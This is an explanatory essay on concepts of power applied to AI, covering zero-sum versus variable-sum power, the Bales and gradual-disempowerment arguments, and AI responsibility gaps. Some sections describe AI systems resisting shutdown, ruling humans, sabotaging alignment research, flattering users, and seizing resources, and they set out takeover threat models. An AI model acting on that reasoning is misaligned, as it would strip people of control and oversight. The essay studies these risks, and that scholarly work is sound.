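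Power can also contract, as credit does when depositors rush to withdraw their savings. Parsons thought McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations against supposed communists in the 1950s, had this effect because it destroyed trust in government. The accusers may have gained some power, but on his account the total fell. He treated constant-sum power as a special case in which a political system runs by routine and creates no new power.

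### What Parsons leaves out

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens replied in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) that Parsons's view was at least as partisan as the one Parsons wanted to replace. Giddens's main objection, quoted by Lukes in *Power* (2021), is that Parsons's definition leaves out the facts that official decisions often serve only part of society and that struggles for power cause the most radical conflicts. The definition takes collective goals for granted, although those goals may themselves result from conflicts in which some people had more power than others. Lukes adds that the exercise of power over people "disappears altogether from view".

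The comparison with banks has the same weakness. A builder who borrows depositors' savings can't give the depositors orders, but a government can use the powers its citizens have entrusted to it against them. In *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, Chazel (1964) made the related objection that power, unlike money, establishes a hierarchy between people.

Giddens accepted that a group can generate power by choosing leaders, who may then achieve what most of its members want, and he did not conclude that power is constant-sum. He later said that power both enables and constrains people. Read thinks this is too general to help much, since one could say that even a slaveowner's power enables a slave to do certain tasks.

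Read considers Parsons's theory the most complete variable-sum account, but objects that it covers only the power of society as a whole. This is like measuring national income without measuring a typical household's. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to explain how the first states formed about 5,000 years ago. Mann thought that these states created much new power, but speculated that most people were worse off because they could no longer leave.

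A variable-sum theory need not be optimistic. Mills could have been right about the American elite even if Parsons was right about power in general. Read also points out that an elite might gain power while the society it rules becomes less capable overall.

Two parties can also gain power over each other at the same time. Baldwin, who studies international relations, argued that this can happen between countries. If two countries begin to trade in things they badly need, for example, each gains influence over the other, as Emerson's theory of dependence would predict.

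### A committee of three

A small voting example lets us count gains and losses of power. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla decide on a bank's loans by majority vote. One measure of Ana's power is how often her vote would settle the result if the other two voted at random. Ben and Carla can both vote yes, both vote no, or split in either of two ways. Ana's vote matters only when they split, which happens half the time, so her score is 1/2. Ben and Carla have the same score.

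| How the bank decides | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| All three must approve | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Ana decides alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A coin decides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana becomes a dictator, her score rises by 1/2, while Ben's and Carla's fall by a total of 1. If the bank requires all three to approve a loan, each member's vote settles the result only when both of the others vote yes, so all three scores fall. A member who mainly wants to block bad loans might still prefer this rule, because it gives everyone a veto. If the bank tosses a coin instead, all three scores fall to zero and nobody gains power, because the coin greatly affects the applicants but doesn't choose between them.

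Suppose the bank replaces the coin with a rule that approves everyone who earns more than $40,000 a year. The three members still have no say over any individual loan, and the rule, like the coin, makes no choices. But somebody may have power over the rule. If the committee can repeal it by majority vote, each member's vote on repeal has the old score of 1/2. If only head office can change it, the committee's power has gone to head office. If nobody can change it, nobody has power over the loans.

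Finally, suppose a system trained on past loans replaces the rule. The members' scores are still zero. Head office may have power through the system, or the system may be a new holder of power if it could have decided otherwise and nobody has effective control of it.

The members lose the same amount of power in all these cases, so an investigator cannot tell from their loss whether anyone has gained and would have to look at whatever replaced them.

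The gain can also be much larger than the loss. Suppose the committee decided 20 loan applications a week and the new system decides 20,000, most of them from people who would previously have gone to other banks or not applied. If the system holds power over its applicants, Ana, Ben and Carla previously held only a small part of that power.

### Measures that settle the answer

Some measures of power would hide these changes. William Riker compared five formal definitions in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*. One of them, by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, covers only the power that comes from a right to vote.

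Their index measures how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time, counted across every possible order. Ana, Ben and Carla can join in six orders. Under majority vote, the second to join always completes the majority, and each of them is second in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3. If Ana becomes a dictator, she scores 1 and the others score 0. Her gain of 2/3 equals the combined loss of Ben and Carla.

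That match results from how the scores are calculated, not from anything about the bank. In every order exactly one member makes the difference, so the scores always add up to 1, and one member's score can rise only if another's falls. Any index that converts power into shares of a fixed total has this property. Shares are useful for comparing the members of one committee, but they can't show whether the committee as a whole has gained or lost power.

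Such an index doesn't work for the coin toss, because no member ever affects the outcome and so there is no power to divide among them. If the scores had to add up to 1, the coin would get the whole 1, which would make it as powerful as a dictator.

The simpler measure in the table doesn't force the total to stay the same, but the total depends on who is on the list. If the coin counted as a fourth member, it would score 1, since turning it over would always change the result. The measure doesn't determine whether the coin or the learning system belongs on the list. A supporter of the instrument view would leave the system off and look for a person to add, perhaps someone at head office, while a supporter of the independent-holder view might add the system. They could report different totals even if they agreed on every fact about the loans.

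In an earlier book, Riker recommended treating democratic politics as zero-sum. He admitted that the participants share some interests, but wanted to simplify the problem so that analysts could concentrate on how to win. That assumption is reasonable for studying an election campaign but poorly suited to asking whether everyone could lose, because it rules that out.

### From AI's gain to humanity's loss

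Bales examines a simple argument that humans will lose power if AI systems gain it:

1. Power has a dual nature, meaning that whenever one party gains it, another loses power.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So other parties, probably including humans, will lose power.

Bales thinks the first premise is true of power-over but false of power-to. One party can dominate only if another is dominated. But a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, while patients become able to do more too.

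Strictly, the first premise is true only of domination, because legitimate power over others, such as a basketball coach's power over players, need not disempower anyone. Bales also avoids calling power zero-sum, because that would require showing that one party gains the same thing another loses, and that the gain and the loss can be measured on a common scale.

The usual reason for believing the second premise is that power helps with almost any goal, where "power" means power-to. The argument therefore uses "power" in different senses in its first and second premises, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

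The argument infers a loss of power from a gain. The reverse inference, that AI must have gained power because humans have lost it, can fail for the same reason. If humans are dominated, someone or something dominates them. But a person who loses the use of a hand loses power-to without anyone else gaining any.

Bales suggests two ways to repair the original argument. One is to show that AI systems would come to dominate humans. The other is to show that humans would lose power because of how AI systems gained or used their own power-to.

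Whether an AI system's gain in power leaves others with less depends partly on how it gains that power. An AI system that invented a better way to mine copper could leave everyone with more copper, but one that bought up all the easily mined copper would leave less for others. What a system does with its power also matters. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that people who plant trees or poison forests decide what will be possible for later generations. An AI system could also shape what is possible for others without giving anyone an order.

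How much humans would lose depends largely on the systems' goals. A program that has one minute to advise on a single share purchase needs few resources, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, could always use more. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such unlimited goals. Systems with modest goals could also use up the resources people need if there were enough of them.

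### Neither too weak nor too strong

The other repair needs a reason why AI systems would rule humans. Bales suggests that a system might want people to work for it, or might want to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor.

Both reasons apply only within a middle range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below that range can't rule humans, and one far enough above it has little to gain from ruling them, because it can do the work better itself and people can't threaten it.

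Some invented numbers illustrate when this range exists. Suppose an AI system would gain 6 from ruling humans but lose 10 in doing so. It has no reason to try. A more capable system might lose only 2 and, because it needs less human help, gain only 4. It would have a reason to try. For a still more capable system, the loss might be 0.5 and the gain 0.1, so it would have no reason to try. But if the gain fell to 0.1 while the loss was still 2, no system would ever have a reason to rule.

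Bales thinks that if AI improves gradually, it may pass through a middle range where it can rule humans and still benefit from doing so. But any system able to rule humans might already be too capable to benefit from it. Even if the range exists, AI rule might be temporary, because a system that kept improving could lose interest in controlling people. With many AI systems, some would probably be in the range at any time, but stronger systems might decide what happened to humans, or those in the range might use AI labour instead.

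Even in the middle range, force might not be the best method. Trading for another country's labour is often cheaper than conquering that country. An AI system that attacked humans would risk retaliation, and humans might use the AI systems they still controlled or ally with its rivals. Trade could also give an AI system power over people, but Bales points out that anyone who argues this would need to explain how the economic relationship disempowers them.

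A system above the middle range might still be dangerous to humans. It would have no reason to rule them, but it might want their land or electricity, and because it would no longer need their work, it would have one less reason to spare them. People could then lose the ability to do nearly everything they now do, even though no one ruled them. The system would gain their resources, but it would not gain the ability to do what people had used them for, such as raise families or hold elections.

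### Where lost power can go

When humans lose power, it can pass to other humans, to AI systems, or to a process with no holder, or it can disappear. Ana, Ben and Carla's bank could be an example of each outcome.

| Where the power goes | What might happen at the bank | How an investigator could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Other humans | Head office sets the lending system's targets and corrects its decisions | Some person or group can change the results in time |
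| AI systems | The system chooses among applicants, and nobody can correct it in time | The system could choose otherwise, and nobody has effective control of it |
| A process with no holder | Competition forces every bank to adopt the cheapest lending rule | Loans continue, but no one who could realistically act can change the pattern |
| Out of existence | The system fails after everyone who could assess a loan has left | The bank can no longer assess loans at all |

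Power has a new holder in only the first two cases. In the other two, humans have lost power that nobody has gained. The instrument view is right if the power goes to other humans, and the independent-holder view is right if it goes to an AI system. If it goes to other humans, the problem may be a concentration of power.

It can be hard to tell a process that no one controls from one that a group of people could change but doesn't. Lukes says that a group exercises power only if its members could have combined or organised to act differently. He quotes Mills's account of fate, which covers events outside the control of any group that is small enough to identify, powerful enough to decide, and able to foresee the results. If five banks do all the lending in a country and could easily agree on a fairer rule, they still have power over the loans, even if they blame competition. If there are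 thousands of banks in dozens of countries and no government can regulate them all, fate is a better description.

When power goes out of existence, by contrast, the outcome itself is no longer available. Some people still get loans under a rule that nobody can change, but if the bank can no longer assess applications, there are no loans for anyone to control. Parsons's contraction of power is similar, since a government that has lost everyone's trust may be unable to run a programme that its opponents can't run either.

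One change can send power to more than one of these places. When Riverside, the hospital in the earlier example, disbanded its radiologists, some power went to other humans, because the vendor of its diagnostic model could now charge it more. Riverside also lost the ability to check the model's readings against those of its own staff, which the vendor didn't gain. A price cap would limit what the vendor could charge, but Riverside would have to hire or train radiologists again to check the readings itself.

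## Whether all humans could lose power with no human gaining it

Riverside can hire radiologists again only if somebody still trains them. If every hospital had disbanded its team, nobody could check the model's readings, even though no hospital wanted this. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could similarly lose most of their influence step by step, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without a coordinated seizure of power. Some critics accept that most people could lose power this way but doubt that everyone could, because somebody would still own the machines.

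### The six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument with six claims.

| Claim | Does it need AI to hold power? |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this. | No, it describes the present |
| 2. People keep these systems serving them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work and thought. | No, it describes the present |
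| 3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results drift away from what people want. | No, only that humans lose influence |
| 4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | No, the AI could be somebody's instrument |
| 5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse. | No, only that humans lose influence |
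| 6. If the systems fail together, humans will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not be able to keep themselves alive. | No, only that humans lose influence |

The fourth claim comes closest to needing a powerful machine. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, illustrates it with clickbait in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (recorded August 2025, published January 2026). Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and its producers know what they are making, but producers who make something better get fewer views. Giving each producer a faithful AI assistant would not change which content gets more views. The assistants are the producers' instruments as long as the producers keep the advertising money, but an assistant that kept the money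 and decided how to spend it would hold power itself.

The third claim depends on people losing the leverage they get from being needed. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud says. He thinks people's deliberate control over their governments is already weak, even in democracies. The first claim is therefore more modest than it sounds, because people may mostly lose the protection of being useful.

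The sixth claim describes a loss of influence, which people might later reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Delegation alone does not meet that condition, because people often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and rules.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

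Suppose humans control an economy that produces 100 units a year. Later the economy produces 10,000 units a year, and humans control 500 of them. They are five times richer, but their share has fallen from 100% to 5%, which is relative disempowerment. If they controlled only 20 units, they would be poorer than when they started, which is absolute disempowerment. In the worst case, people cannot get food or shelter.

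Duvenaud describes how people might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grew around them, with little pressure to take anything from them. Eventually something basic, such as land or energy, would become scarce. One family's acre might then look like a waste of resources that could support millions of virtual beings. He compares this to property taxes, which already push some old people out of houses larger than they need.

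His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so the machines would give up almost nothing by leaving some of it to humans. Duvenaud replied that somebody would have to be able to make that promise on everyone's behalf. Monkeys living beside a growing city might keep their forest if one government decides to protect it, but if the city grows one plot at a time, some neighbour will always want the next strip of trees.

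People can have a smaller share of power without losing what matters to them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) considers the hypothesis alongside Bales's domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement, and argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a retired couple may be able to rely on their pension without knowing how the fund invests.

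The share also has to be humanity's total. If a thousand people owned the entire machine economy, humans would still control 100% of it.

### Davidson's objection

The researcher Tom Davidson thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment mostly leads to power concentrated in a few people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the convincing versions either end that way or rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people did not want it to have. He spent a couple of days on the post and calls it very rough, but it is the most detailed challenge to the claim that *all* humans would lose power.

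Davidson begins with money. If an AI system takes over a lawyer's work, the lawyer loses a salary, but the fees go to whoever owns the system. Humans own the capital, so in an economy without human work all the income would still go to humans, though to far fewer of them. Competition would push owners to let AI run their businesses without supervision, but Davidson sees no reason it would push them to let AI keep the profits.

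Even if AI systems earned wages, people could tax those wages. Davidson also suggests that competition might drive wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can copy an AI quickly. The systems would then save nothing. Another participant in the discussion objected that some companies build up lasting advantages despite competition. Davidson conceded that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs.

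On culture, Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that people with money would still decide what sells. Some would fall for manipulative material and visibly do badly, and others would learn from people who were flourishing.

Davidson's argument about the state is the most important for this question. The leaders of a few dominant countries and a few AI companies might number only dozens. If alignment were solved, each of them could ask a truthful and extremely capable adviser where events were heading. Davidson finds it hard to see why such people would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. They would also deal with one another for years, which usually makes cooperation easier.

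He accepts that all humans could lose power even after developers had solved alignment. He guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The estimate is only relative, and no model or data supports it. If those other outcomes had a 30% chance, the chance of everyone losing power would be 3%, which is not small for something so serious.

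Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the companies' models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. Developers stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects because it makes them look bad, and then start to believe their own products. People who see the problem have too little wealth to change the result. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. The scenario shows how much his objection depends on leaders wanting truthful advice.

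### Whom institutional AI would serve

Kulveit replied that Davidson's argument depends heavily on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between people's wishes tolerably well, Kulveit thinks all humans could still lose power. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees that the danger mostly disappears. Davidson said he would worry much less even if AI were aligned only in the first sense.

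Kulveit's main argument concerns the AI systems that governments and companies will use. If a government's AI served the president personally, it would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. If the AI served the state in general instead, officials might approve whatever it proposed, and no particular person would have much power over it.

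Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. A plausible answer to the first question is that a well-designed republic would not let one official redirect the government's AI, for the same reason that it doesn't let one official command the courts. The safeguards that prevent a dictatorship could therefore also make it harder for anybody to correct the system. The second question is hard to answer without saying how an institution's real interests differ from its official ones.

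*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgment, the people in it get less practice at judging, until they lack the expertise to challenge the AI. They keep their votes and offices, but their authority becomes nominal, in the sense used earlier, as power passes to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". The mechanism is plausible in outline, but the evidence on whether doctors lose skills when they use AI suggests that its strength may vary a lot from job to job.

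Giving everyone a loyal AI might not be enough either. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, supposes, for illustration, that humans now have 60% of the world's agency, corporations 20% and states 20%. If people get AI representatives, corporations and states will get them too, and can pay for more computing power. A person can outsmart a large company today because the company also relies on human brains, but a cheap personal model would probably lose to an expensive corporate one. A company can also design its AI systems to work together, whereas personal assistants serve people who want different things.

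This is a good reason to expect ordinary people to lose power to institutions, but a weaker reason to expect everyone to lose it, because companies have owners and states have rulers. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. A chief executive who refused to automate might lose the job, as Marx's mill owner would have lost her mill.

### What happened to the kings

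Kulveit supports this with a comparison to the British monarchy. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say in what the taxes were and could use the money, but the present king has little say over either. If AI companies paid their profits into accounts in people's names, the account holders might similarly have very little control over how the money was used.

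Duvenaud also gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. He believes they became slightly poorer while the country became much richer.

But British kings lost some of their power through violent conflict. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and that James II lost his throne to a successor who accepted tighter limits. In France, Louis XVI defied his assembly and was also executed. Later British kings, aware of these examples, gave up their remaining power with less resistance. The commenter thinks the AI equivalent would be that machines take over some countries by force and the rest surrender, which sounds more like a conventional AI takeover than a gradual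 one.

Another contributor suggested that ideas mattered too. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no writer on its side was as witty. AI might similarly persuade people to hand over power, but wit may not be scarce in future. If people who wanted humans to stay in charge could pay for even 1% of AI-written material, that material might be about as entertaining as the rest, and readers might prefer it.

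The monarchy is good evidence that formal authority can survive long after real control has gone. The violence does not undermine that point, and it counts a little against Davidson, since Charles I lost even though he could see the danger and had an army. But none of these examples shows people losing power without others gaining it. Every king who lost power lost it to other people, such as members of Parliament, ministers and voters, and the aristocrats' missing fortunes went to industrialists.

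### A game with two owners

A simple game shows how all humans could lose power with no human gaining it. Suppose two owners, A and B, share control of 100 units of resources. Each can keep making the important decisions or delegate them to AI systems, which are better at competing but divert some resources to purposes no human chose.

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | A 50, B 50, no human 0 | A 20, B 60, no human 20 |
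| **A delegates** | A 60, B 20, no human 20 | A 30, B 30, no human 40 |

If B keeps control, A gets 60 by delegating and 50 by keeping control. If B delegates, A gets 30 by delegating and 20 by keeping control. Delegating is therefore worth 10 more to A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both delegate and get 30 each, which is 20 less than if both had kept control, and no human gains what they lose. Neither owner has misunderstood anything, so a truthful adviser that explained the table would not by itself change the result.

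Playing repeatedly could change this. Suppose each owner promises to keep control until the other delegates, and then to delegate for good. An owner who delegates first gains 10 in that round but gets 30 instead of 50 in every later one, a loss of 20 each time. If there is always a one-in-three chance of another round, there will be half a further round on average, so the expected loss is also 10. If the chance is any higher, keeping control is the better choice. Davidson has this kind of cooperation in mind.

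The threat works less well if cheating is hard to see. If B takes five rounds to notice that A has delegated, the chance of another round has to be at least about 80% for the threat to deter A. The threat deters neither owner if the first to delegate gets so far ahead that the other can never catch up.

Owners who care little about the distant future are also hard to deter. Another of the paper's authors told Davidson that leaders might accept a deal like "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which their AI could do as it pleased. As more people accept such deals, others come under more pressure to do the same, because they can't protect the distant future if they don't survive the near term.

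A binding agreement would solve the problem if breaking it carried a fine of more than 10, since delegating would then never be worthwhile. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the fine would have to be more than 20. But even in Davidson's best case, one country's AI could verify another's only by inspecting its code and training data, and the second country might refuse for fear of revealing secrets.

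The owners would also have to agree on how to divide the benefit. Together they have 100 if they cooperate and 60 if they don't. A could demand 65 and point out that B's 35 is still better than the 30 B would have without cooperation, but B could make the same demand. Kulveit's co-author thinks such disputes are another reason elites might fail to cooperate. A regulator with authority over both owners could forbid delegation or require human review, but rival countries have no such regulator.

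Davidson disagrees mostly with the 40 in the last box. If the AI systems did what their owners wanted, both owners could delegate and still have 50 each. In the game, delegated systems divert resources. That could happen because they are misaligned, which would support half of Davidson's claim, or because competition forces the owners to spend the resources on a race that neither wanted. The AI systems may hold the missing power if they are misaligned, but nobody holds it if the resources went into the race.

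The game shows that every human could, in principle, lose power without any human gaining it, even if all of them understood what was happening. It does not show that this is likely, because the numbers were chosen to produce that outcome.

### Would people let it happen?

The two owners have no employees, voters or rioters to worry about. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that gradual scenarios make the same omission. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and all their feedback loops reinforce the danger.

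In one possible countervailing loop, a film studio starts to replace its writers with AI, the writers strike, and the studio agrees to limits. Other unions see the strike succeed and ask for the same limits. Jedlička cites the Writers Guild of America, which contested the use of AI in 2023, and suggests that other highly skilled professionals may also be better placed to organise than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

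The paper gives two historical examples. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to produce similar conflicts, perhaps between "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry and people it has made poorer. These conflicts might begin before the most advanced systems exist, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened.

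The examples show that people resist, but the machines stayed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. A strike also works only while an employer needs the strikers, so resistance is likely to be most effective early, when the danger is least obvious.

Conflict could speed up the loss of power. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people without jobs might become full-time activists because their income would depend on persuading the government to pay them more. A government that faced constant protests, and no longer needed the protesters' work, would have a motive and an opportunity to restrict them. He mentions the Canadian truckers who protested a vaccine rule by driving to the capital and honking for weeks, but who would have no trucks to protest with in an automated economy. Jedlička's criticism therefore applies better to the 2025 paper, which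 touches on revolt only briefly, than to Duvenaud's later account.

Jedlička's point about differences between countries is more damaging to the claim that everyone would lose power. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. AI would probably spread at different speeds and have different effects in each. If even one large region kept effective human control, humanity as a whole would not be disempowered.

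Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that such a region would lose out to its competitors. Duvenaud cites an argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that Prussia began educating its people in the eighteenth century because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers. The elite disliked the change but had to accept it to compete. If competition once forced rulers to share power, it might later force them to take it back. The rulers would still have power, though, unless competition then forced them to give it to machines.

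### Restraining people, aligning systems or changing institutions

The answer affects what people should do. If power is likely to end up with a few people, the first task is to restrain them. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* warns that solving alignment would give immense power to whoever controls AI, because the AI would reliably do what they wanted. Duvenaud says that a general who attempts a coup today has to persuade many soldiers, but someone with administrator access to a robot army would not have to. A government could respond by dividing that access among several offices and letting courts inspect the orders.

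If AI systems are likely to take power themselves, the first task is to align them. Davidson hopes that partly aligned AI could do a lot of this work, since companies could assign millions of copies to alignment research. He therefore thinks moderate misalignment may not last. Systems that are aligned well enough would help improve their successors, while systems that are misaligned enough would sabotage the research, which would lead back to the problem of AI that seeks power.

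If no human is likely to hold the power, people need to change the institutions that make everyone delegate. Kulveit wants something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. Kulveit replies that such schemes rely on the state to enforce property rights, so they work only if people keep control of the state.

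These remedies can conflict. In Kulveit's dilemma about government AI, spreading control widely guards against a dictator but may leave nobody able to correct the system quickly. A strong international authority could stop a race between countries, but anyone who wanted to rule the world would want to control it. Duvenaud thinks stable good outcomes probably need this kind of global coordination, but it frightens him because a bad version might be impossible to undo.

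In practice, the two sides would agree on a good deal. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people lose some influence gradually and then the rest quickly, perhaps in a coup. Weak institutions would make a coup easier, so measures against power concentration would also serve his purposes.

Davidson and Duvenaud disagree more about timing. Davidson would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it, and they might have powerful AI to help. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, government and coordination in place before people lose their influence. Waiting is sensible if people can still strike, vote and overrule AI systems when the problem becomes obvious, but under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis they would be losing those abilities in the meantime.

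## Responsibility and accountability under each view

As long as people can still overrule AI systems, they can also demand that someone answer for the harm these systems do. The law often makes companies pay for harm they could not have prevented, and operators sometimes take the blame for systems they could not control. If responsibility instead fell on whoever had power over the outcome, that would always be a person on the instrument view and might sometimes be a machine on the independent-holder view.

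### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has at least four meanings. A person or thing is causally responsible for harm if it helped cause it. People deserve blame if they did something wrong. They are legally liable if the law makes them pay for the harm or punishes them for it. They are accountable if they have to explain what happened to someone entitled to ask, and face consequences if the explanation is not good enough.

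*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a man who braked at a yellow light and broke his neck when a lorry hit his car from behind. Under the paper's definition, people are responsible for harm if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen. The man could have done so by driving on, but the lorry driver could not. This definition fits power much better than blame, since the man was only trying to obey the law.

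The paper takes its definition from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated the underlying principle in 1969 in order to reject it. In his example, Jones decides to do something wrong. Without Jones's knowledge, a man called Black is ready to force him to do it if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he did it for his own reasons, and most people would still blame him.

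| Kind of responsibility | Responsible without power over the outcome | Power without this responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The lorry driver who could not stop in time | An official who could cancel a discount but never does |
| Blame | Jones | The man who braked at the yellow light |
| Legal liability | A food company that sold a bad tin no inspection could have found | A platform owner who lawfully changes a feed and makes its users miserable |
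| Accountability | A minister who has to explain a mistake from before she took office | Apple and Google, which did not answer to voters for their contact-tracing design |

### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article of that name. A responsibility gap is a case where harm is done and no one meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

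1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it. This means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose a different course.
2. Somebody usually has this control over an ordinary machine.
3. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted.
4. So in some cases, as a passage quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (2025) puts it, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to be responsible for them.
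5. People must therefore either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) illustrates the second premise with a car. If the brakes fail because the manufacturer installed them badly, the manufacturer may be at fault. If the car works as it should, the driver is responsible for what it does.

Matthias's notion of control is close to the effective control in Lazar's test for power. If nobody can understand and correct the purchasing agent in time, the agent may have power over a supplier, and the people at the firm may escape blame for the same reason. But a responsibility gap could also open when nobody, including the machine, has power over the outcome.

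*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to crimes by AI agents. The law doesn't treat the agent as a person, and neither the developer nor the user who gave it the task could predict what it would do. The paper mentions several reasons why an agent might depart from its instructions, including errors, misalignment and hidden instructions from a third party. Hidden instructions are a poor example of a responsibility gap, because whoever planted them is plainly to blame.

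The third premise also claims more than the evidence supports. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions about fares each month, and tests show that one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Nobody can predict which answers will be wrong, but the airline can predict that about 100 a month will be. That estimate is enough to decide whether to launch the chatbot, add a warning or set money aside for refunds.

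### Answering for the decision to deploy

One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for choosing to use something they cannot control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but chose to drink before getting into the car. Similarly, a company that uses a system it knows is unpredictable knowingly exposes other people to risk. Whether it deserves blame depends on how large the risk is, what the system is good for and what precautions the company took.

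This reply covers most present cases, but not all. A company might test a system thoroughly, monitor it and warn its users, and the system might still hurt someone in a way that no known test would have revealed. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for people who think such gaps cannot be closed and "deflationists" for people who think existing institutions can cope with them. A deflationist can point out that when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road, nobody concludes that traffic law has broken down.

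Some philosophers look for a kind of responsibility that could fill the gap. According to *The Accountability Horizon*, Tigard emphasises the forward-looking duty to put things right, while Goetze argues that people can be vicariously responsible for the systems they are morally entangled with. A parent who apologises for a window their child broke accepts roughly this kind of responsibility. Neither proposal needs anyone to have been at fault, but they may not satisfy victims who want someone punished. *The Accountability Horizon* says Danaher has analysed this problem as a "retribution gap".

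### Liability without fault

Another reply is that the law can make a company pay without finding it at fault. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) explains that under strict liability, producers of a learning system would be responsible for the harm it caused even if its designers never intended any. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) goes further and calls responsibility a "nonproblem". It argues that people hold each other responsible to encourage good behaviour, and that society benefits when manufacturers bear the financial risk of defects. On this view, nobody needs to decide whether the machine or its designer was to blame.

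Strict liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but only if victims claim compensation. Suppose a $50,000 precaution would prevent ten losses of $10,000 each. A company that must pay for every loss would save $50,000 by taking the precaution. If only a quarter of the victims claim, the company expects to pay $25,000 in damages, so letting the harm happen is cheaper. The Spanish pensioner would probably not have hired a lawyer over her small discount even if she had known about the error.

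Under strict liability, a company can pay every victim in full and never find out why its system went wrong. Strict liability also helps least with serious crimes, because a conviction usually requires proof of what somebody intended or knew.

### Obstacles to finding out who is responsible

Long before Matthias, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it harder to hold people to account. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes four barriers:

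- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible for the result.
- **Bugs.** People come to regard errors as a natural feature of software, and stop asking who should have caught them.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** A clerk tells a customer that the computer made a mistake, and the customer has nobody else to ask.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim full rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

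One of Nissenbaum's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. Programming errors contributed, but so did the manufacturer's decision to remove mechanical safety devices that earlier models had, which anyone looking only at the programming errors would have missed.

The word "hallucination" can now work the way "bug" does if it makes a chatbot's false statements sound like something that merely happens to a company. Nissenbaum's barriers can hide people who are responsible, which distinguishes them from Matthias's gap. When the barriers do this, the remedy is better records and clearer duties, not a new theory of responsibility.

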